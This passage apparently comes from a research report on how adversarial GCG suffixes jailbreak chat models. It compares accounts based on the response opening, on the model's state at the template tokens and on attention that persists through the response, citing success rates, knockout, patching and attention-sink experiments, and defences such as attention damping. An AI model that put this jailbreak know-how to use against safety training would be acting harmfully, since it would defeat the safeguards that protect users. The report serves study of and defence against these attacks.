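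There is still a rougher argument that an opening token tends to contribute more to training than a later one. The training signal for a token depends on the gap between the model's prediction and the target, so a token that already has probability 0.5 produces about half the signal of one with a probability near zero. But a refusal may contain five opening tokens and three hundred later ones, so the later ones could contribute as much or more in total.

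The learning-rate condition is also stricter than it looks, because it limits how far training can move the model in total. If ε and δ are both 0.01, and the scores at the opening are no more sensitive to the parameters than those later on, the condition also keeps the opening's probabilities within about 0.06 of the base model's, a change far too small to turn compliance into refusal. Lyu and colleagues assume that training succeeds at the opening. The theorem is best read as a claim about relative speed, that a model's predictions move more slowly where it is already confident.

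Bach and colleagues offer a different gradient account, based on a token's position rather than its predictability. They argue that early tokens receive a stronger signal because they have shorter chains of dependency behind them. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them collect gradient from many terms of the training objective, while a late token contributes to few terms beyond its own. The argument about dependency chains seems better suited to older recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time. In a transformer, the loss at token 200 passes back through the same number of layers as the loss at token 1. Their main evidence is that the divergence between Llama-3.1-8B's aligned and base versions falls from about 1.8 near the start of a response to about 0.5 later. This confirms the pattern on a newer model but is also consistent with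 other explanations.

A divergence of 0.5 is not negligible either, since only 0.04 per token was enough to matter in the previous section's invented example. However, much of the remaining divergence may have no bearing on safety. When Bach and colleagues listed the tokens to which the base model still gave a higher probability than the aligned model did, most were punctuation, formatting and common words.

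The two accounts predict different results from training on a refusal that begins where the model gives it low probability, say 50 tokens into a harmful answer. On the account of Lyu and colleagues, the refusal's first words should produce a strong training signal despite coming late, because they are improbable. If lateness itself weakened the signal, such examples should teach the model little. Recovery training uses these examples, and Qi and colleagues found that it considerably raised the divergence at later tokens. Their measurements of harmful fine-tuning also fit the account of Lyu and colleagues, since the gradient was largest at the first few tokens, where the safety-trained model gave the harmful answers the lowest probability.

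For supervised training on refusals, a simpler explanation may be enough. The training data contain no half-written harmful answers, so the training doesn't directly change how the model continues one, whatever the size of the gradients. The gradient argument is needed more for preference training, where the data include harmful answers and the model learns to disfavour them.

### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

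If models continue in the direction of the text so far, the start of a response should matter no more than any other point. Lyu and colleagues tested this by cutting a refusal off at a random point, adding the first tokens of a harmful answer, and letting the model continue. In the crane example, the response might begin with a refusal to discuss paper cranes and a sentence of reasons, followed immediately by "To fold a crane, start with a square sheet".

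Success rates were above 75% on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it, and as few as ten tokens could turn a refusal into compliance. A version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with some further training on plain refusals allows a direct comparison between inserted and prefilled text.

| Length of the harmful text | Inserted into a refusal | Prefilled at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 76.6% | 75.3% |
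| 50 tokens | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 75 tokens | 83.6% | 81.6% |
| 100 tokens | 85.8% | 84.3% |

Beginning the response with a refusal made almost no difference to whether the model complied. This counts against any account in which the first few tokens determine the outcome, because the model complied even after it had begun to refuse. A model with recovery training, which had learned to refuse after a harmful opening, was also more vulnerable when the harmful text came later. Twenty-five tokens of harmful text succeeded 18.4% of the time inside a refusal, compared with 3.8% at the start of the response.

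The scoring probably overstates the attack's success rate. Lyu and colleagues counted a success whenever the next 50 tokens contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so an off-topic answer would count. So would an answer that went back to explaining the refusal without using a listed phrase, which may be more likely when the model has already apologised. The true rate for inserted text could therefore be somewhat below the rate for prefilled text. But the error would have to be very large for the results to fit the view that only the opening matters.

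The view survives if it is amended to say that a suffix has to get the model to start complying, whether at the opening or later. The opening is merely the easiest place to do this, since that is where the model normally chooses whether to comply. But if a few words of harmful text can overturn a refusal, a few words of refusal can presumably overturn a harmful answer. The harmful answer then continues because the model seldom writes those words, and the model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has written doesn't alone determine how often it does. The experiment inserts the change of course by hand, so it doesn't show how often a model would change course by itself, or whether a suffix still in the context would make this rarer.

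### Tests that include a suffix

Nearly all of this evidence concerns safety training or text supplied by hand, with no suffix in the prompt. Lyu and colleagues describe a GCG suffix as another way of putting the model in a state that makes harmful continuation more likely, but they report only that training against inserted text cut GCG's success from 34.5% to 2.5%. The experiments show that an opening can be enough, but not that a suffix acts only by producing one.

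The published numbers do permit a crude check. For a request x, let q(x) be the probability that the suffix produces the target opening, and r(x) the probability that the model goes on to a harmful answer when someone prefills that opening without the suffix. If the suffix works only through the opening, its success rate on x is

q(x) × r(x) ≤ r(x)

Averaged over many requests, a suffix should then never succeed more often than prefilling its own target does.

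In Qi and colleagues' tests of Llama-2-7B-Chat on HEx-PHI, GCG succeeded 36.5% of the time and a five-token prefill 42.1%, which is consistent with this limit. The comparison is imperfect because the prefills were the beginnings of actual harmful answers, and the GCG runs kept a safety-focused system prompt that the prefilling runs did not have.

Bach and colleagues' results for the same model exceed that limit. On AdvBench, GCG averaged 51.0% over five searches, while prefilling the target openings achieved 23.0%. The average means little because the searches varied so much, with a standard deviation of 42.9 points. But for the spread to be that wide, at least one of the five suffixes must have succeeded on some 70% of the requests or more, about three times the supposed limit. Perhaps that suffix produced openings that committed the model to answering more firmly than its target would have.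 Otherwise it was doing something on Llama 2 that the opening alone doesn't do, which would fit the finding of Ben-Tov and colleagues that suffixes can make an already prefilled attack more successful. With the three newer models, prefilling succeeds so often that a suffix could add at most 4 to 14 percentage points. The view may be truer of some models than of others.

A more direct test leaves the suffix in the prompt and changes the opening of the response. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* did this with its own defence, which forces only the first token, usually to "I". On 50 AdvBench requests with GCG suffixes, the defence cut the attack success rate from 98% to 0% on Vicuna-7B and from 32% to 0% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4's average harmfulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.88 to 1.08 for Vicuna and from 2.54 to 1.00 for Llama.

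This is the best evidence for the view from tests of suffixes themselves. The model could attend to the suffix at every step of the response, but the suffix still failed to bring it back to compliance. Starting with "I" doesn't itself commit the model to refusing. With the same token forced on a harmless question about wrapping presents, Llama 2 wrote "I'm glad you asked!" and gave the instructions. Once the response no longer began with "Sure", these suffixes apparently had little influence on even the next few words.

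However, forcing "I" both removes "Sure" and supplies the start of a refusal, so either change might explain the result. The paper separates these effects only for PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the whole request. There, forcing the neutral token "Hi" reduced the success rate on Vicuna from 88% to 46%, and forcing a refusal token reduced it to 6%. On Llama 2, "Hi" left the rate at 18% and a refusal token reduced it to 0%. Without the same control for GCG, it is hard to say how much the suffix's effect depends on "Sure". Reversing a refusal is also harder than preventing one, so a suffix too weak to overcome a refusal that has already begun might still help keep a compliant response from becoming a refusal.

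The same paper contains a counterexample to the simplest version of the view. The researchers took "I" as the response's first token and optimised new suffixes to make the model continue with "am happy to help". In the example they print, Llama 2 began with "I'm happy to help!" but refused from the next sentence on. None of the attacks succeeded, on 20 requests and four models. The paper suggests that "Sure" sends the model down a different internal path. It may matter more that "happy to help" is a general offer, whereas GCG's usual target introduces the specific answer the user asked for. It is unclear how often the friendly opening appeared, and the failures on the other three models may show only that the suffixes didn't transfer, since the researchers optimised them on Llama 2 alone.

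## The view that the suffix acts on the model's state before the response starts

The second view holds that the suffix changes the model's states at the template tokens, weakening the signal that normally leads to a refusal. The model produces its first word from its state at the last template token, which can draw on everything in the request and the suffix. If it writes "Sure" where it would have written "I cannot", that state must already be different. Because the cache keeps the template tokens' states for the whole response, they could still influence it long after the opening.

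### The refusal direction

This view grew out of a finding about refusals in general. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that a chat model's tendency to refuse depends largely on a single direction in its internal states. To find it, they ran the model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, recorded its state at the end of each, and subtracted one average from the other. If a is the recorded state at a given layer, the refusal direction is

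v = mean(a over harmful instructions) − mean(a over harmless instructions)

The inner product ⟨a, v⟩ then measures how strongly a state signals refusal. Removing the direction from the model's states made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

They then used the direction to study one adversarial suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small open model. They added the suffix to 128 harmful instructions and, as a control, added a random string of the same length. The refusal signal at the last token before the response was strong for the bare instructions and stayed strong with the random string, but dropped to about the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix.

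The cause may lie in the attention heads that contributed most to the signal. With the random string, these heads attended mainly to the request. With the adversarial suffix, they attended mostly to the suffix, so they copied less from the tokens that made the request harmful. The random string rules out the simplest explanation, that any extra text would draw attention away from the request. But the experiment tested only one suffix on one model with under 2 billion parameters.

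Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave them 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it had not been optimised for, making 990,000 combinations per model. For each combination they calculated what they call the suffix push, the amount by which the suffix weakens the refusal signal just before the response:

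push = ⟨a without suffix, v⟩ − ⟨a with suffix, v⟩

They also measured how far the suffix moved the state in all other directions, and how strongly the request signalled refusal before they added a suffix. They then used a logistic regression to estimate how well the three quantities together predicted whether the attack succeeded. The coefficients are on a common scale, so a coefficient further from zero means a stronger association.

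| Model | Suffix push | Shift in other directions | Refusal signal of the bare request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct | 3.05 | 0.29 | −1.29 |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.45 | −0.78 | −4.85 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.61 | −0.28 | −1.38 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.06 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

The suffix push was the best predictor on every model except Vicuna, where the request mattered more. With the other quantities at their averages, a push one standard deviation larger nearly tripled the odds of success on Llama 3.2 and multiplied them by about 37 on Llama 2. The shift in other directions looked important for Llama 2 when Ball and colleagues tested it alone, with a coefficient of 2.54, but the coefficient became slightly negative once they added the push to the regression. Suffixes that change the model's state a lot apparently tend to succeed because much of that change weakens refusal.

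The measured quantities explained about 69% of the variance on Qwen and 19% on Llama 3.2, so other factors must determine many of the outcomes on Llama 3.2. For suffixes found on Qwen and tried on Llama 3.2, the regression showed no significant effects, probably because so few of those attacks worked.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about jailbreaks in general. It presents evidence that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce a model's perception that a prompt is harmful.

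These results also fit the first view, that a suffix only has to change the opening. The suffix push describes the model's state just before it writes anything. A weaker refusal signal makes "Sure" more likely, and that opening alone might then lead the model to comply in the rest of the response. On that view, every number in the table helps explain how the suffix changes the opening.

### How a suffix weakens the signal

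An attention head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so its contribution to the refusal signal can be split by source. Let Aᵢⱼ be the attention that token i pays to token j, and let cⱼ be the amount that a unit of attention to token j adds to the signal. The head contributes

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ cⱼ

A suffix can reduce this sum in two ways. Attention weights add up to one, so any weight on the suffix leaves less for other tokens, including those of the request. The suffix's own tokens may also have negative values of c, in which case attending to them lowers the sum.

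Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head places 0.8 of its attention on the request about folding a paper crane, where c is 5, and the rest on tokens where c is zero. The head then contributes 0.8 × 5 = 4 to the refusal signal. If a suffix whose c is zero takes 0.6 of the attention away from the request, the contribution falls to 0.2 × 5 = 1. If the suffix's c is −1, the contribution falls further, to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

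Arditi's attention measurements show the first effect. Yin, Han and Li (2026) found signs of the second in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*. They tested several kinds of attack, including GCG, on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They kept only the pairs, from about 10,000 attempts, in which the model refused the plain request but answered the attacked version. This left 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. They then traced the refusal direction backwards from the middle layers to measure how much each attention head contributed to it.

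Some heads, mostly in the early layers, were active when the model refused a harmful request and much less active when an attack succeeded. Yin and colleagues broke down these heads' outputs by token and found that the text added by the attack contributed negatively. Other heads, in the middle layers, stayed active under attack and responded even more strongly to the added text.

One experiment tested whether the early heads matter by intervening on eight of them while the model processed requests it normally refused. The attack success rate rose from 0% to over 95%, with no attack in the prompt. Suppressing a few early heads is therefore enough to stop most refusals, though real attacks may also use other routes.

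Their results differ from those for the single suffix on Qwen, which made the model represent harmful requests almost as if they were harmless. On the two Llama models, the middle layers still carried a substantial refusal signal at the end of the instruction when the attack succeeded. The two findings are compatible if the signal can fall far enough to change whether the model refuses without disappearing. The mix of attacks may also explain some of the difference, because a method that rewrites the whole request could affect the model's state differently from a string of gibberish.

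How deep a suffix's influence reaches depends partly on whether it usually erases the evidence of harm from the template tokens or only weakens it. If a suffix erased all of that evidence, the template tokens' cached states would contain nothing to prompt a refusal later in the response. If it only weakens part of the signal, the cached states contain both the suffix's effect and some remaining evidence that the request is harmful, and either could influence later tokens.

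### Cutting the routes out of the suffix

Ben-Tov and colleagues investigated where the suffix's information has to go for an attack to succeed. They collected about 1,200 GCG suffixes and 741 harmful instructions, and checked their Gemma2-2B results on two other models.

The knockouts described earlier blocked either the suffix's route to the template tokens or its route to the response. The flip rate is the share of previously successful attacks that failed once the route was blocked.

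Blocking the template tokens from attending to the suffix defeated the most attacks, even though the response tokens could still attend to it. If a suffix worked mainly as an instruction that the model attends to at every step, many of those attacks should still have succeeded. Blocking the response tokens from attending to the suffix defeated fewer attacks, and it left in place the changes the suffix had made to the template tokens' states.

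Blocking the route defeated most attacks even when the researchers prefilled an affirmative opening, with a flip rate above 0.6 for most suffixes. The first view could explain the result without the prefill, because the block may have brought back the opening "I cannot", but that explanation does not fit the prefilled case.

In the crane example, the response already begins "Sure, here is how to fold a paper crane", and it can still attend to the suffix. The only change is that the template tokens no longer contain anything copied from the suffix, and in most cases this stops the model from giving the instructions. The template tokens' states must therefore still influence the response after the opening, which is stored influence.

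The earlier finding that many suffixes strengthen attacks with a prefilled opening also supports this view. If a suffix's only effect were to produce an opening, it would not strengthen an attack that already supplies one.

A flip rate of 0.6 also means that up to 40% of a suffix's attacks still succeeded despite the block. For some of these requests, the opening alone may have been enough, consistent with the first view. Others may have relied on the response's direct access to the suffix, which the block didn't remove. The flip rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

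The most serious doubt is whether the block does more than cancel the suffix. Knockouts can cause damage themselves, and the template tokens sit at a sensitive point, directly before the response. Blocking the other route has a smaller effect, which shows that interfering with attention to the suffix isn't always so destructive, but the response tokens might tolerate interference better. The blocked attacks could be compared with attacks that use the same prefilled openings but have exclamation marks in place of the suffix. If the block only cancels the suffix, the two should succeed about equally often. A much lower success rate for the blocked attacks would suggest that the block itself pushes the model towards refusal or incoherence.

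### Restoring a failed attack

The knockouts show that most attacks need the route to the template tokens. The patching experiment tests whether the information on that route is enough for an attack to work. In 300 matched pairs, Ben-Tov and colleagues restored most of the successful suffix's effect by copying only the attention outputs at the template tokens into the failed run. When they also copied the outputs for the first few response tokens, the attacks improved only a little.

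The patched run never contained the successful suffix, so its response tokens could attend only to the failed one. If the attack depended on response tokens repeatedly attending to the successful suffix, copying a few states from before the response should not have made it work.

However, the failed string was also an adversarial suffix. It may have been able to suppress late refusals and failed only because it couldn't produce a compliant opening. If so, the patch supplied the opening and the failed suffix prevented later refusals. Patching into a run with a random string instead of the failed suffix would rule this out.

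The prefilled knockout is better evidence than patching that the altered states matter after the opening, because patching also changes the opening. The small gain from patching a few response tokens suggests that, once the template tokens carry the right information, the model can compute most of the rest without further patching.

### Dominance and universality

Some suffixes break refusal on many more requests than others do. Ben-Tov and colleagues call these suffixes more universal, and they looked for an internal property that would explain the difference.

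They settled on how far the suffix dominates the information that reaches the template tokens. At each layer, the attention output o at a template token is a sum of vectors, one from each earlier token. Let o_S be the part of the sum that comes from the suffix. Apart from scaling, the dominance score is the inner product

⟨o_S, o⟩

The score is high when the suffix's contribution is large and points in the same direction as the total. It is low when the suffix receives a lot of attention but passes on little information, or when other tokens' contributions cancel out the suffix's. This makes the score a better measure than attention weight, which doesn't measure what a token passes on.

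GCG suffixes had unusually high dominance scores, which is why the paper describes them as hijacking attention. The scores also had a correlation of 0.55 with universality. Suffixes that take over the template tokens more completely tend to work on more requests, which makes sense if the request's own content then has less influence. However, this correlation accounts for only about 30% of the variation. One reason may be that dominance measures only the size of a suffix's contribution, so two suffixes could dominate equally while only one of them weakens the refusal direction. The suffix push measures this effect on the refusal direction and so complements dominance, though the two measures come from different sets of suffixes and mostly different models.

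The correlation led to a defence that requires no retraining. While the model processes the template tokens, the defence scales down the strongest 1% of the contributions they receive. This should greatly weaken a suffix that depends on a few very large contributions but have little effect on an ordinary request, whose influence is spread over many tokens and layers. Across three models, the defence reduced the attacks' success rate from 60% to 9%, 16% and 24%. The models' scores on general tests of usefulness fell by about 2 points or less.

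The defence also tests the mechanism, in one respect more convincingly than the knockouts do. The damping is mild enough that the model still works normally, so general damage is unlikely to explain the fall in attack success. Like the first knockout, though, the defence changes the opening of the response as well as anything that follows, so the result supports the pathway but does not show how long its effect lasts.

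These were also suffixes that GCG had found on undefended models. An attacker who knew about the damping might find suffixes that spread their influence over many smaller contributions. The correlation suggests that such suffixes would be less universal, but it covers only the kind of suffix that ordinary GCG produces.

### A short pathway with a lasting effect

The prefilled knockout is evidence that the suffix still influences the response after it reaches "Sure", even though the critical pathway ends at the template tokens. The altered states still affected the response when the opening was prefilled and no longer depended on them.

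It is unknown how far past the prefilled opening the template tokens keep influencing the response. A response that reads "Sure, here is how to fold a paper crane. I cannot help with that" counts as a flip, and so does one that starts refusing only at token 150. If nearly all the flips came right after the opening, the stored influence might last only one more sentence. The suffix would then have to change both the opening and the decision immediately after it, and the first view would need only a small amendment. If refusals were spread over the whole response, the template tokens would be influencing it in a way that inspecting the opening could not reveal. Counting where each refusal began would settle much of this, and the experiment already generates the necessary responses.

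Stored influence may fade, because the dilution that Xiang proposed for prompts would also affect the template tokens. But *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* notes that chat formatting tokens tend to receive far more than their share of attention, so they might hold their influence longer than ordinary text. For the template tokens to matter at token 200, the model would have to keep attending to them, and they would have to keep supplying information about the suffix.

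Anyone who holds the second view also has to explain why GCG attacks on Vicuna and Llama 2 stopped working when the response had to begin with "I", although the suffix had already altered the template tokens' states as usual. Since the refusal signal in the cache was weakened, one might have expected the models to continue "I can help with that", but they refused. So the stored influence is apparently too weak to overcome even a one-word start on a refusal, at least in those two models.

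The two sets of results are consistent if the opening and the stored states both affect whether the model goes on to comply, and if many attacks need both. A compliant opening with unaltered template states often fails, as in the prefilled knockout on Gemma. Altered states with a refusing first token also fail. On models that follow almost any opening, such as the newer ones that Bach and colleagues prefilled with success rates above 85%, a compliant opening may be nearly enough, and the stored states may add little. No one has run both interventions on the same model with the same suffixes, so the relative importance of the opening and the stored states could depend on the models tested (Gemma 2, Llama 2 and Vicuna) as much as on suffixes in general.

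## The view that the suffix keeps acting through the response

The third view is that the model keeps using the suffix while it writes the answer, which this report earlier called direct influence. Safety training leaves some chance that a compliant response will turn into a refusal. On this view, the suffix keeps that chance low for as long as the model can attend to it.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *AttnGCG*, reported attacks that produced the target opening and then a refusal, so a suffix does have later refusals to prevent. They also found that attacks succeeded more often when the opening's tokens attended more strongly to the suffix, but the opening is only the first few tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that blocking the response's attention to the suffix broke comparatively few attacks, which is the most direct evidence so far against the view that the suffix keeps acting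 through the response. The studies that support the view examined attention, style and a single swapped word, and none of them measured what an ordinary GCG suffix does deep in a response.

### Attention sinks

Attention weights add up to one, so an attention head with nothing useful to copy must still put its attention somewhere. Models learn to put it on a few particular tokens, called attention sinks, usually the first token of the context. Gu, Pang and colleagues found sinks across autoregressive language models, even small ones. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, by Wong, Zhang and colleagues, describes a separate class of sinks that behaves differently.

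*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* finds that the tokens of adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks too. Amplifying the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut attack success by up to 84%. The first figure must be a relative change, since no rate can rise by 276 percentage points, and the second presumably is too. If so, the largest cut would reduce a 50% success rate to 8%. According to the paper, the sinks have this effect because they perturb the model's states along the refusal direction, and the perturbations add up from layer to layer until the refusal signal is weak.

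The 84% can be explained without any influence on the response tokens, although it looks like evidence for persistence. A sink draws attention from the tokens after it, which include the template tokens as well as the response. The paper's abstract refers only to "subsequent tokens", which covers both, and the build-up it describes runs through the layers of the network, not along the response. Weakening the suffix's sinks for every later token would weaken them for the template tokens first. The damping defence of Ben-Tov's group changed only what the template tokens received, yet at best it cut attack success by 85% in relative terms. To show an influence on the response tokens, a researcher would have to weaken the sinks only for tokens well into the response, say from the fiftieth onwards.

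Heavy attention is also a poor guide to influence, as Xiang found with ordinary prompts. Gu and colleagues suggest that sinks may store surplus attention without contributing content. Such a sink could still help a jailbreak by drawing attention away from the request. If it did so at token 200, the model would copy less of the evidence that the request was harmful, and the suffix would still be preventing a refusal. This is probably the most plausible way for a gibberish suffix to keep acting, but nobody has shown that it happens that late.

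Adversarial text can also influence a response without drawing much visible attention. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) studied adversarial text placed before the request instead of after it. In successful attacks, the tokens of the target opening attended mainly to the request at most layers, and the adversarial text drew more attention only in the early layers. Someone who looked only at the later layers might have concluded that the text had little effect.

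Attention sinks also complicate the removal test. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* reports that a model writes gibberish when software drops the oldest tokens of a long conversation to save memory, and that keeping the first four tokens prevents this. Deleting a suffix would leave those first tokens in place, so a complete collapse is unlikely. But if the suffix receives a large share of the attention, deleting it disturbs the model more than deleting a random string would, which makes the random string a weak control. A better control would be a harmless string that receives about as much attention as the suffix.

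### Suffixes that set a style

Some suffixes have an effect that is visible at the end of an answer. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, used Llama-2-7B-Chat to rewrite the answers to 1,000 harmless prompts as either verse or numbered points. They then searched for one suffix per style that would make a model answer any prompt in that style. For each suffix, GPT-4 judged whether the style appeared in answers to 500 harmless prompts and whether the model complied with the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench.

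| Model | Style | Harmless answers in that style | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Verse | 88.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Numbered points | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Verse | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Numbered points | 88.4% | 88.3% |

Running the search on harmful answers instead of harmless ones, which makes it an ordinary attack, also produced some suffixes that set a style. One made the model answer in bullet points, and others made it produce repetitive text or text resembling a BASIC program.

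The suffix's influence reaches the end of the answer in some form, since a poem is as recognisable in its last stanza as in its first. Carried influence, where the model continues the style of what it has already written, is enough to explain this. A response that starts with "1." will go on to "2." whether or not a suffix is in the prompt. The model sometimes names the style outright. Asked for tips on staying healthy, the model with the BASIC suffix began by saying that the tips were "written in the style of a BASIC program". A model that had never processed the suffix would very likely continue that sentence in the same way.

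However, direct influence is more likely here than with GCG. GCG scores a suffix only on the opening of the response, while this search scored it on the entire target answer, so a suffix that helped with the fifth numbered point would have scored better. Even if these suffixes do keep acting through the response, GCG's may not.

The study's measure of influence can't distinguish between the three views. Zhao and colleagues recorded the model's last hidden state before the response for the prompt alone, the suffix alone and the two together, then correlated the combined state with each of the others. With a row of exclamation marks as the suffix, the correlation was 0.99 with the prompt and 0.01 with the suffix. With GCG suffixes, it was 0.57 with the prompt and 0.73 with the suffix. They argue that this state contains all the features needed to generate the response. In a transformer, that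 is true only of the response's first token, because later tokens attend to keys and values computed inside the layers, not to the final layer's output. The correlations therefore show only that a GCG suffix can dominate the choice of the first token, which is true under all three views.

The most informative result is for verse on Llama 2, where the suffix set the style of nearly nine in ten harmless answers but produced no harmful ones. An influence that lasts to the end of a response is therefore not enough to defeat safety training. The suffix has to affect whether the model refuses, not just the style of its answer. Zhao and colleagues checked for style only on harmless prompts, so it isn't known whether Llama 2 wrote its refusals in verse. If it did, the suffix was shaping the whole response without changing the decision to refuse.

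Numbered points worked much better as an attack. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because many harmful requests call for step-by-step instructions. It may also help that a response starting with "1." can't open with "I cannot". The same difference appeared without a suffix. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless answers in numbered points, it complied with 72.7% of harmful requests, compared with 4.9% after fine-tuning on verse. The format seems to weaken refusals, and a suffix may only need to start the response in that format.

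### Swapping the first token of a response

The best evidence that one early piece of text can keep acting comes from an experiment unrelated to jailbreaks. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three small reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. These models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning nearly always began with one of four words. It tended to be long when it began with "Okay" or "Alright" and short when it began with "To" or "First".

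This could be carried influence, with "Okay" leading to a rambling second sentence and so on. To rule that out, the experiment took a chain of reasoning r that began with one word, z, and replaced only that word with another, z′:

(z, r₂, … r_K) → (z′, r₂, … r_K)

Liu and colleagues left the other K − 1 tokens unchanged and had the model continue from the edited text. They then compared how many more reasoning tokens it produced with and without the swap. If the first word acted only through the text it led to, the swap should have made no difference.

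Swapping the opening word to "To" made a large difference to the remaining length. For grade-school maths problems whose reasoning originally began with "Okay" or "Alright", the figures below give the remaining length after the swap as a share of the remaining length without it.

| Tokens kept, including the swapped one (K) | Qwen, 1.5B | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% | 36% | 39% |
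| 100 | 23% | 45% | 47% |
| 150 | 27% | 48% | 48% |
| 200 | 29% | 47% | 51% |

Changing one word still cut the remaining reasoning by about half or more with 199 identical tokens in between. On the smallest model, the remaining reasoning fell from 1,461 tokens to 419. The effect weakened between 50 and 100 tokens but barely changed after that. The opposite swap lengthened the remaining reasoning, from 48 tokens to 510 on the smallest model, although only a third of the problems had short chains that lasted 200 tokens. Accuracy on the shortened chains fell by no more than about three percentage points at K = 200, so the edited text didn't simply confuse the models. The effect was smaller on programming problems, where the swap to a short-reasoning word removed only 5% to 13% of the remaining length.

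Liu and colleagues then looked for the places where the first word mattered. At each position they compared the model's predictions under a short-reasoning first word and a long-reasoning one, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. With m as the average of the two distributions, it is

J_t = ½ KL(p_short ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_long ‖ m)

The 10% of positions with the highest values accounted for 69% to 82% of the total. These peaks were larger and more frequent early on, but they also occurred late. The model tended to attend more to the first word at the peaks than elsewhere.

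The masking test blocked attention to the first word wherever J_t exceeded a threshold. This shrank the difference in length between reasoning that began with "First" and reasoning that began with "Okay" by 51% to 96%. Blocking attention at every third position had a smaller effect, even though the targeted mask covered at most 23% of positions. The targeted mask is therefore unlikely to have worked by disrupting the model in general. A further test kept the first word but, only at the peaks, sampled from the model's predictions given the other word. Reasoning that began with "First" became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long, and reasoning that began with "Okay" became 53% to 90% shorter.

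So a model can keep attending to one early token, and attention at a few steps can determine the rest of the text. The masking result is slightly weaker evidence of late influence than the swap, because the mask also covered attention peaks near the start, where a changed prediction would alter all the later text.

If a suffix worked like this, it would probably have most of its effect at the few points where a refusal could begin, such as the start of a new step. Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn in training to associate words such as "Okay" with long reasoning. This is a reason to doubt that suffixes work the same way, because models have not learned such an association for a string of gibberish, and GCG selects the string only for its effect on the opening of the response.

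The design needs three changes before it can test a suffix. First, swapping the suffix for a harmless string also changes the states of the template tokens, so the researcher would have to keep those states as they were to separate direct influence from stored influence. Second, the mask should apply only after token K, at the positions where the suffix changes the predictions most, with a mask at regular intervals as the control. Third, the outcome would be whether the continuation turns into a refusal. Every chain of reasoning has a length to measure, but many compliant responses never turn into refusals, so the test needs a model that switches fairly often and more than the three continuations per edited text that Liu and colleagues sampled. The removal test addresses much the same question by deleting the suffix altogether, but the mask would also show at which points in the response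 the model uses the suffix.

### What a short suffix can control

A suffix can determine only a limited amount of the response, however long it keeps acting. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measured how many input tokens an attacker must control to force a model to produce an exact output. In a tiny model (70 million parameters) with random target tokens, forcing one token took about 12 input tokens, forcing two took 17 and forcing four took 33. Fort's overall estimate is about 8 input tokens for each output token. At that rate, a 20-token suffix could dictate only two or three tokens of the response.

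Yet GCG suffixes regularly produce openings longer than three tokens. The likely explanation is that "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request is much easier to force than random tokens. Fort's theory counts bits, and it extends naturally to this case. Suppose that trying a new suffix is like drawing a new response at random. An outcome with probability p then turns up about once in 1/p tries, so finding a suffix that produces it takes log₂(1/p) bits of selection. For an exact text a, the cost is

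−log₂ p(a | x) = Σ_t −log₂ p(a_t | x, a₍<t₎)

Specifying a token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, while specifying one that the model would have written half the time anyway takes one bit. Once the model has written "Sure, here is", specifying most of the restated request takes close to zero additional bits.

A 20-token suffix contains about 20 × 15.6 = 312 bits. Fort found that controlling one bit of output took about 8.3 bits of input, so at that rate the suffix could control about 38 bits of output. The last two rows of this table use the invented probabilities from the earlier example about refusing to fold a paper crane.

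| What the suffix has to bring about | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| 200 exact tokens, chosen at random | 3,100 bits |
| 200 exact tokens, each with probability 0.5 | 200 bits |
| Any compliant opening (probability 0.05) | 4 bits |
| Any compliant opening, then 100 tokens without a refusal (0.05 × 0.13) | 7 bits |

A suffix's budget is far too small to force 200 exact tokens, even when each one is likely, but it is ample for compliance in any wording, because so many different answers would count. If a suffix keeps acting to the end of a response, it must do so by keeping the model in a mode of answering, while the model itself supplies the words. The style suffixes and the first-token swaps fit this. For example, "Okay" can add a thousand tokens of reasoning without determining what any of them will be.

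The calculation is rough because it applies a ratio from a tiny model to much larger ones. It also implies that likely text should take fewer bits to produce, but Fort reports that initial experiments with natural-language text in place of random tokens showed no big difference. Perhaps those targets were natural sentences that were still improbable in their context. GCG's long openings are better evidence that likely text takes fewer bits, since they come from real attacks on chat models. The calculation also doesn't show where the 7 bits have their effect. All of them might go toward the opening and the template tokens' states, or some might go toward preventing a refusal at token 90.

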